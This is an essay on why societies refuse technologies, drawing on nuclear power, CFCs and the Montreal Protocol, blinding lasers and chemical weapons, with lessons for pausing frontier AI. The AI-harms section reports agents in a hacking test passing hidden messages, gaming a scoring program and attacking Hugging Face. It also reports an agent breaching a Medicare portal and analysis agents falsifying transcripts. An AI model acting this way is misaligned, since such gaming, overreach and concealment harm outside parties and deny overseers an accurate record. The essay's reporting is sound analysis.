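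### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material. About 140,000 people left their homes, though most people nearby received a smaller dose of radiation than they would from a chest X-ray.

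American nuclear power was already in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and they had begun to cancel reactors. AI Impacts attributes the decline more to safety rules, which it says raised construction costs tenfold. The accident added to both the rules and the opposition. In 1973, the government projected that nuclear power would provide 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s.

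Chernobyl did far more harm. A reactor there exploded during a test in April 1986, and it had no strong containment building like the one in Pennsylvania. About 30 people died within months, and thousands who had been children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which doctors could usually treat. The World Health Organization and other bodies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Some estimates that also count people across Europe who received tiny doses run to tens of thousands. The Soviet government said nothing for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant.

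Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the country's last reactors closed in 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but about 94% of voters rejected the plan in a referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

In 2010, Germany's government decided to keep its reactors running longer. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of this phase-out by 10–30 percentage points. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had been large since the 1970s, so Fukushima strengthened an existing campaign. Other countries kept their reactors after the same accident.

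The tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident killed nearly 20,000 people. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, though more than 2,000 people from the region died from the stress and disruption of evacuation and its aftermath. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that at least 1,280 people in Japan also died of cold by 2014, because electricity became more expensive when the reactors stopped and people heated their homes less.

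The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how Germany's power plants would have run without the nuclear phase-out. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 version of their paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a lower total, €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from pollution.

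According to the statistics website Our World in Data, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. But coal smoke kills through heart and lung diseases that also have other causes, so no one can trace a particular death to a particular plant. A reactor accident, by contrast, happens at a known time and place and has a known operator. People may therefore refuse the technology whose harm is easiest to trace, even if the alternative kills far more of them.

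But opponents of nuclear power had concerns that death rates don't capture. Fukushima drove more than 150,000 people from their homes, and the Japanese government feared for a time that it might have to evacuate Tokyo. An average over past accidents is also a poor guide to the worst possible one. Many Germans objected to nuclear waste as well. Still, AI Impacts is right that Chernobyl was mainly a reason to design reactors responsibly, and that much of the public instead took it as a reason to abolish them.

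Some of these refusals are now ending. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, and the Italian government approved a bill that year to allow new reactors. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015. The owner of Three Mile Island plans to restart the undamaged reactor, after Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy its electricity for data centres. People still remember the accidents, but expensive gas, climate change and now AI have made it harder to go without nuclear power.

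### Blame and credit for regulators

Traceable harm matters most when some official has to approve a technology. Suppose that an approval has a probability *p* of ending badly. If society gains *G* when things go well and loses *L* when they don't, approval is worthwhile as long as

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

An official who gets credit *c* for a success and blame *B* for a failure does best to approve only if

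*p* < *c* / (*c* + *B*)

If, for illustration, *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, society should accept a risk of up to 10%. If *c* is 1 and *B* is 99, the official accepts a risk of only up to 1%, and so refuses a worthwhile technology with a 5% risk. The official also faces few consequences for this mistake, because people seldom find out what they would have gained from a technology that was refused.

Officials occasionally get credit for refusing a technology. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, and received a medal from President Kennedy after the drug caused severe birth defects elsewhere. People could see that she was right only because other countries had approved it.

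AI Impacts isn't sure whether anyone designed this asymmetry deliberately, or whether AI regulators would have it, but suggests considering something like medical ethics boards for AI. At present, most developers can train a model without asking permission, so no official can be blamed for approving a harmful one. A licensing rule would change that. But the asymmetry would probably be weaker than in medicine, because AI companies know what a refusal costs them and have the resources to complain loudly. The asymmetry would also do little to prevent harms that nobody could trace to an approval.

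### AI harms that lead to a company

AI's harms differ greatly in how far along the chain they get.

| Harm | What people can observe | Cause | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into computers | The break-in, if someone keeps and checks records | Usually one developer's model | The developer |
| People die after using chatbots | The death and often the conversation | Disputed, often several | The chatbot company |
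| Companies hire fewer office workers | A gap between employment and its earlier trend | Many | No single employer or developer |
| People slowly lose influence to AI | Very little at any one time | Many | Nobody in particular |
| Humans lose control of AI | Only early signs | A model that may not exist yet | Developers and governments, if they act beforehand |

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were accidentally impossible. AI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and began looking for ways to cheat. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’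 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of which joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI got a security alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected its own agents to the attack the next day. Although OpenAI had developed the agents, it needed more than a week to discover what they had done. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. One OpenAI team had seen some of this activity, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

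Outsiders depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they learned. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR praises the company's openness but worries that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

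Anyone with the right instruments could measure strontium-90, but the evidence about AI agents usually sits on the developer's own servers. If an unknown group had used an open-weight model to do the same thing, investigators might have had no transcripts at all. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

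The exact cause of the attack is also uncertain, although the evidence clearly traces the attack to OpenAI. The 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and that its agents rarely gave up. One could conclude that companies need better tests and stronger barriers, or that nobody should build agents this capable yet, so the evidence doesn't settle what OpenAI should stop doing.

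In the Australian case, the victim didn't notice the harm. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox, which staff checked the next day. The public heard about the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the email (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). As far as anyone knew, the agent had not seen any personal information.

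The deaths that families blame on chatbots are much more serious. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, filed three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers parents' allegation that ChatGPT drew up the schedule their daughter followed to come off the medicine that kept her alive.

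These cases involve a named victim, a named company and often a written record of the conversation. The courts have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm and whether the company is responsible for it. Suicide usually has several causes, and a chat log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Companies also dispute their responsibility. OpenAI, for example, denies liability for a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

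State governments have also sued OpenAI, eight of them on a single day in October, with many claims like those that Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Oregon sued in November, seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026), which is about two weeks of OpenAI's revenue. Such suits may well make chatbots safer for teenagers, but a company can meet these demands and keep training larger models. As with the test ban, the suits will probably stop the visible harm without restricting the underlying technology.

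### Harms that lead to nobody

Suppose a country has a million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend would predict, because companies hired fewer people without laying anyone off. AI could be the cause, but higher interest rates or a correction after a few years of excessive hiring could also explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on whether the earlier trend would have continued.

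Someone who loses a job to a machine knows the employer and the date, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application doesn't know whether the job went to an AI system, another applicant or nobody. So even if AI did cause most of the gap, few of the people affected could prove it or would know whom to blame. They might still vote for politicians who promise to restrain AI, since voters need less proof than a court does, but they could just as easily blame immigration or the central bank.

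A slower harm would be even harder to see. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did more of this work, they would need people less, and people's wishes would count for less. Each step might look sensible, such as a firm automating its accounts or a ministry using AI to draft its rules. No single step would cause the damage, and people might notice it only when they could no longer reverse it. This is a prediction, and people could use their votes to keep control. But if it is right, a society that waits to act until it can trace the harm to its source will act too late.

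### Loss of control

Many supporters of a pause worry most that a powerful AI system will escape human control altogether. Nobody can observe this before it happens, and if it went badly enough, nobody could make rules afterwards. People refused atmospheric nuclear testing after measuring fallout, but to prevent a loss of control they would have to act on theory and on smaller incidents that may not resemble it.

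Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, treats the Hugging Face attack as such an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he admits that it's easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Amodei has some interest in publicising OpenAI's failures, though the essay also says that less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. His forecast is a judgement, since METR's evidence shows that agents coordinated and attacked a target nobody had given them but can't show what more capable agents would do.

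### Whether warning events change policy

Several cases support the view that warning events matter. Harrison credits Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the ozone hole and Fukushima with helping later protests to succeed. The Medicare breach had consequences within weeks, even though Albanese called its direct effects minor. In November, Australia announced a new AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider a new crime for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. But Australia was already working on AI standards, so the breach probably sped up an existing plan more than it created a new one. None of these measures would stop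 anyone from developing frontier AI.

AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents from decades ago, and it offers two possible explanations. The accidents may have changed people's minds, or opponents may use memorable examples to defend views they would hold anyway. Germany's decisions give some support to both. Its government extended the life of its reactors in 2010 despite Chernobyl, which suggests that the accident's influence had faded. The government then reversed that decision within days of Fukushima, which is hard to explain unless the accident itself mattered.

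People also tend to overlook warnings that did not lead to restrictions. Governments did not impose a general ban on risky virus research after Covid-19, even though it killed millions and some scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory. One likely reason is that nobody has established where the virus came from.

Even a clear warning can lead governments to pursue a dangerous technology rather than restrain it. The Castle Bravo test showed how terrible hydrogen bombs were, but also that they worked, and the superpowers went on building them. An AI system that breaks into well-defended computers may likewise frighten the public and impress the military. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon. A government could take that as a reason to restrain everyone or to make sure its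 own side has the best models first.

Warning events seem to change policy, at least where their cause is clear and some group already has a proposal. But policy may not change fast enough for AI. Nine years passed between Castle Bravo and the test ban, and Australia doesn't expect to legislate until 2027. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is roughly right, agents could become capable of a catastrophe before governments have finished responding to the first warning.

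## Whether something else can do the same job

A warning is easier to act on when people can give up the dangerous technology and keep most of its benefits. Refrigerators once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, nobody had to give up refrigerators, because chemical companies developed other gases to cool them. The treaty is probably the most successful refusal of a profitable civilian product, so people often offer it as a model for AI. Whether it is a good model depends largely on whether something else could provide most of the benefits of frontier AI.

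### What a substitute changes

Suppose a technology gives its users benefits worth *B* a year, and a substitute provides a fraction *q* of them at an extra cost of *c*. The yearly price of refusing the technology then falls from *B* to

(1 − *q*) × *B* + *c*

If *B* is $100 billion, *q* is 95% and *c* is $3 billion, refusal costs $8 billion a year instead of $100 billion.

A substitute can also split the industry that would otherwise fight a ban. Suppose five companies each earn $100 million a year from the old product, and one of them is well ahead in developing the substitute. After a ban, the leader would earn $200 million a year and the other four $50 million each. The industry would lose $100 million a year, but the leader would gain $100 million, so the leader has a reason to lobby for the ban. Without the ban, the leader may not be able to sell the substitute at all, because few customers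 will pay extra to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people.

### CFCs from 1974 to 1987

CFCs came into use around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. When Molina and Rowland proposed this, nobody had yet observed the ozone layer thinning.

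The first CFC restrictions were on aerosol sprays, where pump sprays and other propellants worked nearly as well and cost little. Sunstein (2008) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada and a few European countries imposed similar bans. Harrison estimates, very roughly, that protest raised the chance of these bans by 5–25 percentage points.

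A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont, the biggest, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the aerosol bans, and their idle factories kept prices low for more than a decade. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays because most of their governments had refused to adopt similar bans.

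Then the pressure eased. The Reagan administration disliked regulation, and by 1983 official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss had fallen to 2–4%. DuPont had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s but stopped around 1981 because they would have cost more than customers would pay.

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Researchers disagreed for several years about whether CFCs had caused it, but the public was alarmed anyway.

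In 1986, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September, DuPont publicly supported a worldwide limit. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company also had commercial reasons. Strict American rules seemed inevitable, and an international agreement would bind its European competitors too. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and the factories to make them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep smaller competitors out.

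Refrigerator makers could accept such prices because a refrigerator contains very little gas. If the gas made up 0.5% of the refrigerator's price, a tenfold increase in the price of gas would make the refrigerator only 4.5% more expensive.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The United States had proposed a 95% cut in CFCs, and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. They settled on halving the use of the main CFCs by 1999 and freezing the use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

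The American government had calculated that the treaty's benefits would far exceed its cost. Sunstein cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the treaty would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits by 2165, mainly by preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion (both in 1985 dollars). If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. The agency supported the treaty, and its figures give a lot of weight to people who won't be born for a century. But even if it overestimated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still exceed the cost.

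### How the treaty grew

For most other countries, the benefit of joining was less obvious. A small country gets nearly the same ozone layer whether it joins or not, so it might prefer to stay out and keep using cheap CFCs. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) explains how the treaty made joining more attractive. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer members' extra costs of complying.

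A simple model shows how the two measures work together. Let *n* be the share of the world market inside the treaty, *t* what an outsider would lose if the whole world market were closed to it, *c* the cost of joining, and *f* the payment from the fund. A country joins if

*t* × *n* > *c* − *f*

If *t* is 40, *c* is 10 and there is no fund, a country joins once members make up more than 25% of the market. If a fund pays 8, the country joins once they make up more than 5%. Each country that joins raises *n* for those still outside, so membership can grow quickly after a slow start. Inside Climate News reports in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that India, which had been planning to expand CFC production, at first resisted joining. It joined in 1992, after governments set up the fund. The fund began with $240 million and had received more than $2.5 billion by 2009.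 Developing countries also got ten extra years to make their cuts.

Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, but Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that the threat was credible because members worried that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened to break its commitments in the 1990s, other members' hints at trade restrictions were enough to dissuade it.

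The treaty also became much stricter. A two-thirds majority could speed up the cuts for every member, without each parliament having to ratify the change. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

DuPont's statements over these years show that an industry's forecasts can be unreliable. Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont* quotes a letter from early March 1988 in which the company's chairman told senators that the science did not yet justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel found ozone thinning over the northern hemisphere too, the company called for a total phase-out. The market at stake was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site, quotes DuPont's testimony from January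 1990 that a phase-out by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Less than two years later, the company adopted 1996 as its deadline for CFCs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. Its substitutes eventually made more money than its CFCs had, according to CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

### Whether the substitutes or the rules came first

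Sunstein writes that American industry changed its position in 1986 apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. If so, the treaty mostly confirmed a change companies were already making, and we can learn little from it about refusing a technology that has no substitute yet.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, considers this a mistake. DuPont resumed its research only in 1986, after governments had signed the Vienna Convention and begun negotiating limits. The company's position statement from that September supports DeSombre. DuPont wrote that it had identified suitable compounds for some uses by 1980, but that neither the market nor regulators had given it a reason to develop them. It thought it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

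European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for signs of one in American patents. The study compared 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the candidates rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or by about 135% under a more cautious method. The rise was gradual and became statistically clear only in 1989, whereas companies hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty.

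Patent data can't fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other events at the time. Scientists firmly blamed CFCs for the ozone hole in 1988, and the United States began taxing CFCs in 1990. By 1995 the tax had reached $5.35 a pound, and many of the chemicals cost about three times what they would have without it. But Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for molecules that no consumer product used, so pressure from shoppers probably wasn't the main cause of the rise.

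The record supports DeSombre more than Sunstein. Chemists knew the substitute molecules long before the treaty, and companies were already selling two of the 14. But making the rest work in real refrigerators took years of testing and investment, which companies undertook mainly because they expected regulation. As the substitutes improved, governments found it easier to tighten the rules, which made further research more worthwhile. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) estimates that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty.

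### Cheating where the substitute cost more

Some reasons to cheat remained even when substitutes were available. In the 1990s, converting a car's air conditioner to a new gas cost $200 to $800, so some garages refilled old ones with smuggled CFCs. DeSombre reports that in some American ports, CFC smuggling was second in value only to drug smuggling. The trade was likely to shrink by itself as old cars wore out.

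A more serious case emerged in 2018, when American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012. All countries were supposed to have stopped producing the gas, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators found foam factories there that used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

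It took about six years to expose a large violation of the ozone treaty, even though nearly every country had joined, good substitutes existed and anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close around 2066, and the extra emissions probably delayed this only slightly. A few years of undetected frontier AI development could matter far more.

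### Blinding lasers

Armies accepted a ban on blinding lasers partly because they could keep almost all their other weapons and uses of lasers. In October 1995, governments agreed to prohibit laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, when a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising a portable one. Soldiers could still shoot the enemy, and they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people. The treaty does not cover accidental blinding from legitimate uses of lasers. Crootof associates successful weapons bans with several traits, including the availability of other means to the same end, and in this case the other means were mostly better.

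The permitted lasers are not very different from the forbidden ones, since a laser made to dazzle at long range can blind someone standing close to it. The ban has largely held anyway, probably because an army would gain so little by breaking it. If a permitted kind of AI were as close to a forbidden kind, the temptation to break the ban would be much greater.

### Substitutes for frontier AI

The most plausible alternatives are the models people already have, narrow systems for fields such as medicine, and slower development with more safety work.

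| Substitute | Expected benefit it keeps | Whether a rival would accept it | How easily someone could turn it into frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Today's benefits and some growth | Companies might, if all of them stop; a country that is behind has less reason to | Fairly easily, by training them further or using them for research |
| Narrow systems | A lot in some sciences, little in office work | Probably not | With difficulty, but the same chips and staff could build general models |
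| Slower development with more safety work | Nearly all, but later | Only if its competitors slow down too | Very easily, because it is the same technology |

**Existing models.** In the earlier example of what would be lost in a pause, existing models provided a fifth of the eventual benefit. That invented figure may be too low, because people are still learning to use the models. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but much of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around them. If a similar reorganisation doubled the value of existing models, they would provide two-fifths of the eventual benefit.

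A company could accept a freeze on frontier AI as long as its competitors had nothing better to sell. Governments would find it harder to accept because it preserves the leader's advantage. The strongest public models are American, so China would have to agree to stay behind.

Existing models are also among the best tools for building the next ones. They can write software and help with research, and developers can improve them with further training that takes much less computation than starting again. The gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators don't help anyone make CFCs. A pause that allowed people to use existing models would therefore have to restrict what they used them for, which is hard to check.

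**Narrow systems.** AlphaFold 2, developed by DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't write a letter or break into a computer. Its training took about 3 × 10²¹ operations by an outside estimate, under a third of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval. But ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the level at which they would ban training completely. An agreement would have to ban such systems or exempt them, and an exemption would give developers an incentive to describe general models as narrow. For example, a model that reads papers, plans experiments and writes its own software would be general even if its developer called it a "science assistant".

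Narrow systems work best where researchers have plenty of data and a clear measure of success. They could provide a good part of AI's benefit to biology, especially since a new drug needs years of human trials however it was discovered. They would provide much less of the commercial benefit, because AI companies mostly sell general assistants that help with office work and programming. An army might want a narrow system that steers drones, but it would not feel safe with that system if its enemy had a general one that could also plan campaigns and find weaknesses in the army's networks.

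Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had made their drug-discovery software search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

**Slower development with more safety work** would keep nearly all of the benefit but deliver it later. It is an odd substitute, because developers would still be building the technology that worries people. But if the safety work succeeded, the result would be the closest equivalent to an ozone-safe refrigerant, an AI system that is as capable as the dangerous kind but that people could reliably control.

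The history of CFCs suggests that a rule could help create such a system. If governments allowed only models that developers could show to be safe, the company with the best safety methods would gain customers, much as DuPont did. Its competitors would probably suspect it of using safety as an excuse to push them out, as European chemical companies suspected DuPont of doing.

But chemists in 1986 had a much easier problem. They knew the danger came from chlorine, so they could draw up a short list of similar molecules with less of it or none. AI researchers have no comparable list, and no agreed test that would show a highly capable model is safe. Even the chemists either missed or accepted that the gases replacing CFCs in refrigerators were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

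Developers would also keep their chips and researchers, so any of them could speed up again almost at once. To deter them, a penalty would have to outweigh what they expected to gain. Barrett's 1999 article gives a reason to doubt that it would. Cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good, because keeping everyone in line then takes severe penalties, and these also hurt whoever imposes them, which makes the threat hard to believe.

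None of these candidates would clearly earn a leading developer more than frontier AI. Alphabet, for example, owns both Google DeepMind and a company that uses AI to design drugs, but it can sell general models to far more customers. The companies most likely to gain from a freeze are those that build products on existing models and worry that the next model will make those products obsolete. They could be useful allies for supporters of a pause, but they are much smaller than the developers, whereas DuPont was the largest producer in its industry.

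### Whether anything can substitute for general intelligence

Some would say that looking for a substitute is a mistake. CFCs did a limited number of jobs, and chemists could replace them one job at a time. People use general intelligence to work out how to do any job, including jobs nobody has thought of yet. No collection of narrow tools could cover all those jobs, and whoever had a general system could also use it to make better narrow tools.

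One reply is that customers pay for particular jobs, and people can already do most of them. Suppose a piece of work costs $100 when a person does it, $30 with an existing model and $10 with a future one. The future model would save $90, but the existing one already saves $70, or 78% of that. Industries also tend to call their products irreplaceable. In 1986, the American CFC industry's lobbying group concluded that fully satisfactory alternatives would not arrive "in the foreseeable future". Ten years later, rich countries had stopped making CFCs for almost every use.

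This reply is convincing for work that people or existing models can do reasonably well, which probably includes most of what AI companies sell today. It is much weaker for things that neither can do however much is spent, such as curing a disease that researchers have studied for decades without success. It also fails where the goal is to be better than a rival. A country that kept to existing models might become easier to attack if its neighbour built better ones, whereas switching to the new refrigerants did not make a country easier to attack when its neighbour still used CFCs.

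## Whether people regard the technology as wrong

Some people would refuse a technology even if nothing could replace it, because they think making or using it is wrong. Engineers can't easily overcome that objection by improving the technology. People who gave up CFCs to protect the ozone layer would have no reason to avoid a version that didn't damage it, but someone who thinks it is wrong to clone a child may still object even if scientists made cloning safe. If most people in a society share such an objection and expect everyone else to share it, the technology is taboo there.

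### How a taboo differs from a cost

The simplest way to include morality in an actor's decision is to treat it as a cost, *K*, added to any penalty. If *K* is $10 billion for a company that expects no penalty, the company will pass up a gain of $8 billion but not one of $12 billion. An actor that strictly obeys a taboo never considers the forbidden option, so a larger gain changes nothing. Most real prohibitions fall somewhere in between. The difference between a moral cost and a strict taboo matters most when a technology is improving quickly, because a growing gain eventually exceeds any fixed cost.

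The best-known account of such a prohibition is *The Nuclear Taboo* by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999). It defines the taboo as a belief about using nuclear weapons, distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The belief restrains governments and changes how people classify weapons. They count nuclear and chemical weapons among the "weapons of mass destruction" and treat the rest as "conventional". A government that wants others to see it as civilised has to respect this division, and they can shame it if it doesn't.

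A less welcome effect, according to Tannenwald, is that people who concentrate on the forbidden weapons pay less attention to what armies do with the permitted ones. In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional bombs with the combined explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

People can shame a violator only if they can tell that a rule was broken. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that two armies can understand a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas a rule allowing "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

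A weapon may also go unused because it isn't very useful. If so, we would expect armies to start using it wherever it works, and officials to discuss only practical matters such as targets, stocks and retaliation in their private papers. If there is a taboo, we would expect some officials to call the weapon wrong, armies to sometimes go without it where it would have helped, and those who use it anyway to try to hide it.

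### Chemical weapons

Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the taboo on chemical weapons owes a lot to accident. In 1899, governments meeting in The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had built such shells yet, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Both sides then used gas in the First World War. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces.

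After the First World War, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas, hoping to win tariffs and military funding, but they frightened people so much that they strengthened the case for a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on using gas first, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like other weapons. That treaty never took effect, but governments based the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on it. Each time, diplomats could say they were only repeating an older rule.

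Price and Tannenwald reject the explanation that armies avoided gas because it was not much use, since armed forces often judged that it would be useful. In the Pacific, American troops fought Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been extremely effective, and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. The United States still didn't use it. Historians point out that most armies in the Second World War were poorly prepared for gas warfare, which gave them a practical reason to avoid it. Price and Tannenwald reply that the armies were unprepared partly because law and public disgust had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. This is plausible, but it makes the taboo hard to separate from ordinary military caution.

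The taboo did not protect everyone equally. The 1899 ban applied only to wars among the countries that had signed it, which regarded themselves as civilised. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and its foreign minister defended this in 1988 by telling Europeans that they lived "on a civilized continent". But neither country claimed, as Germany had, that gas was a humane weapon, and Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.

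Syria has been a harder test of the taboo against chemical weapons. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that the gas moved the United States to threaten force, when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the war had not. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argues that the attack reinforced the taboo, because there was a wide outcry and both sides denied using gas.

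The denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because avoiding American missiles also gave the Syrian government a practical reason to lie. It also kept using gas after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019 and attributed nearly all of them to the government. Syria's leaders seem to have experienced the taboo as penalties imposed by other countries, which often failed to deter them. But other governments would hardly have imposed those penalties if they had thought of gas as just another weapon.

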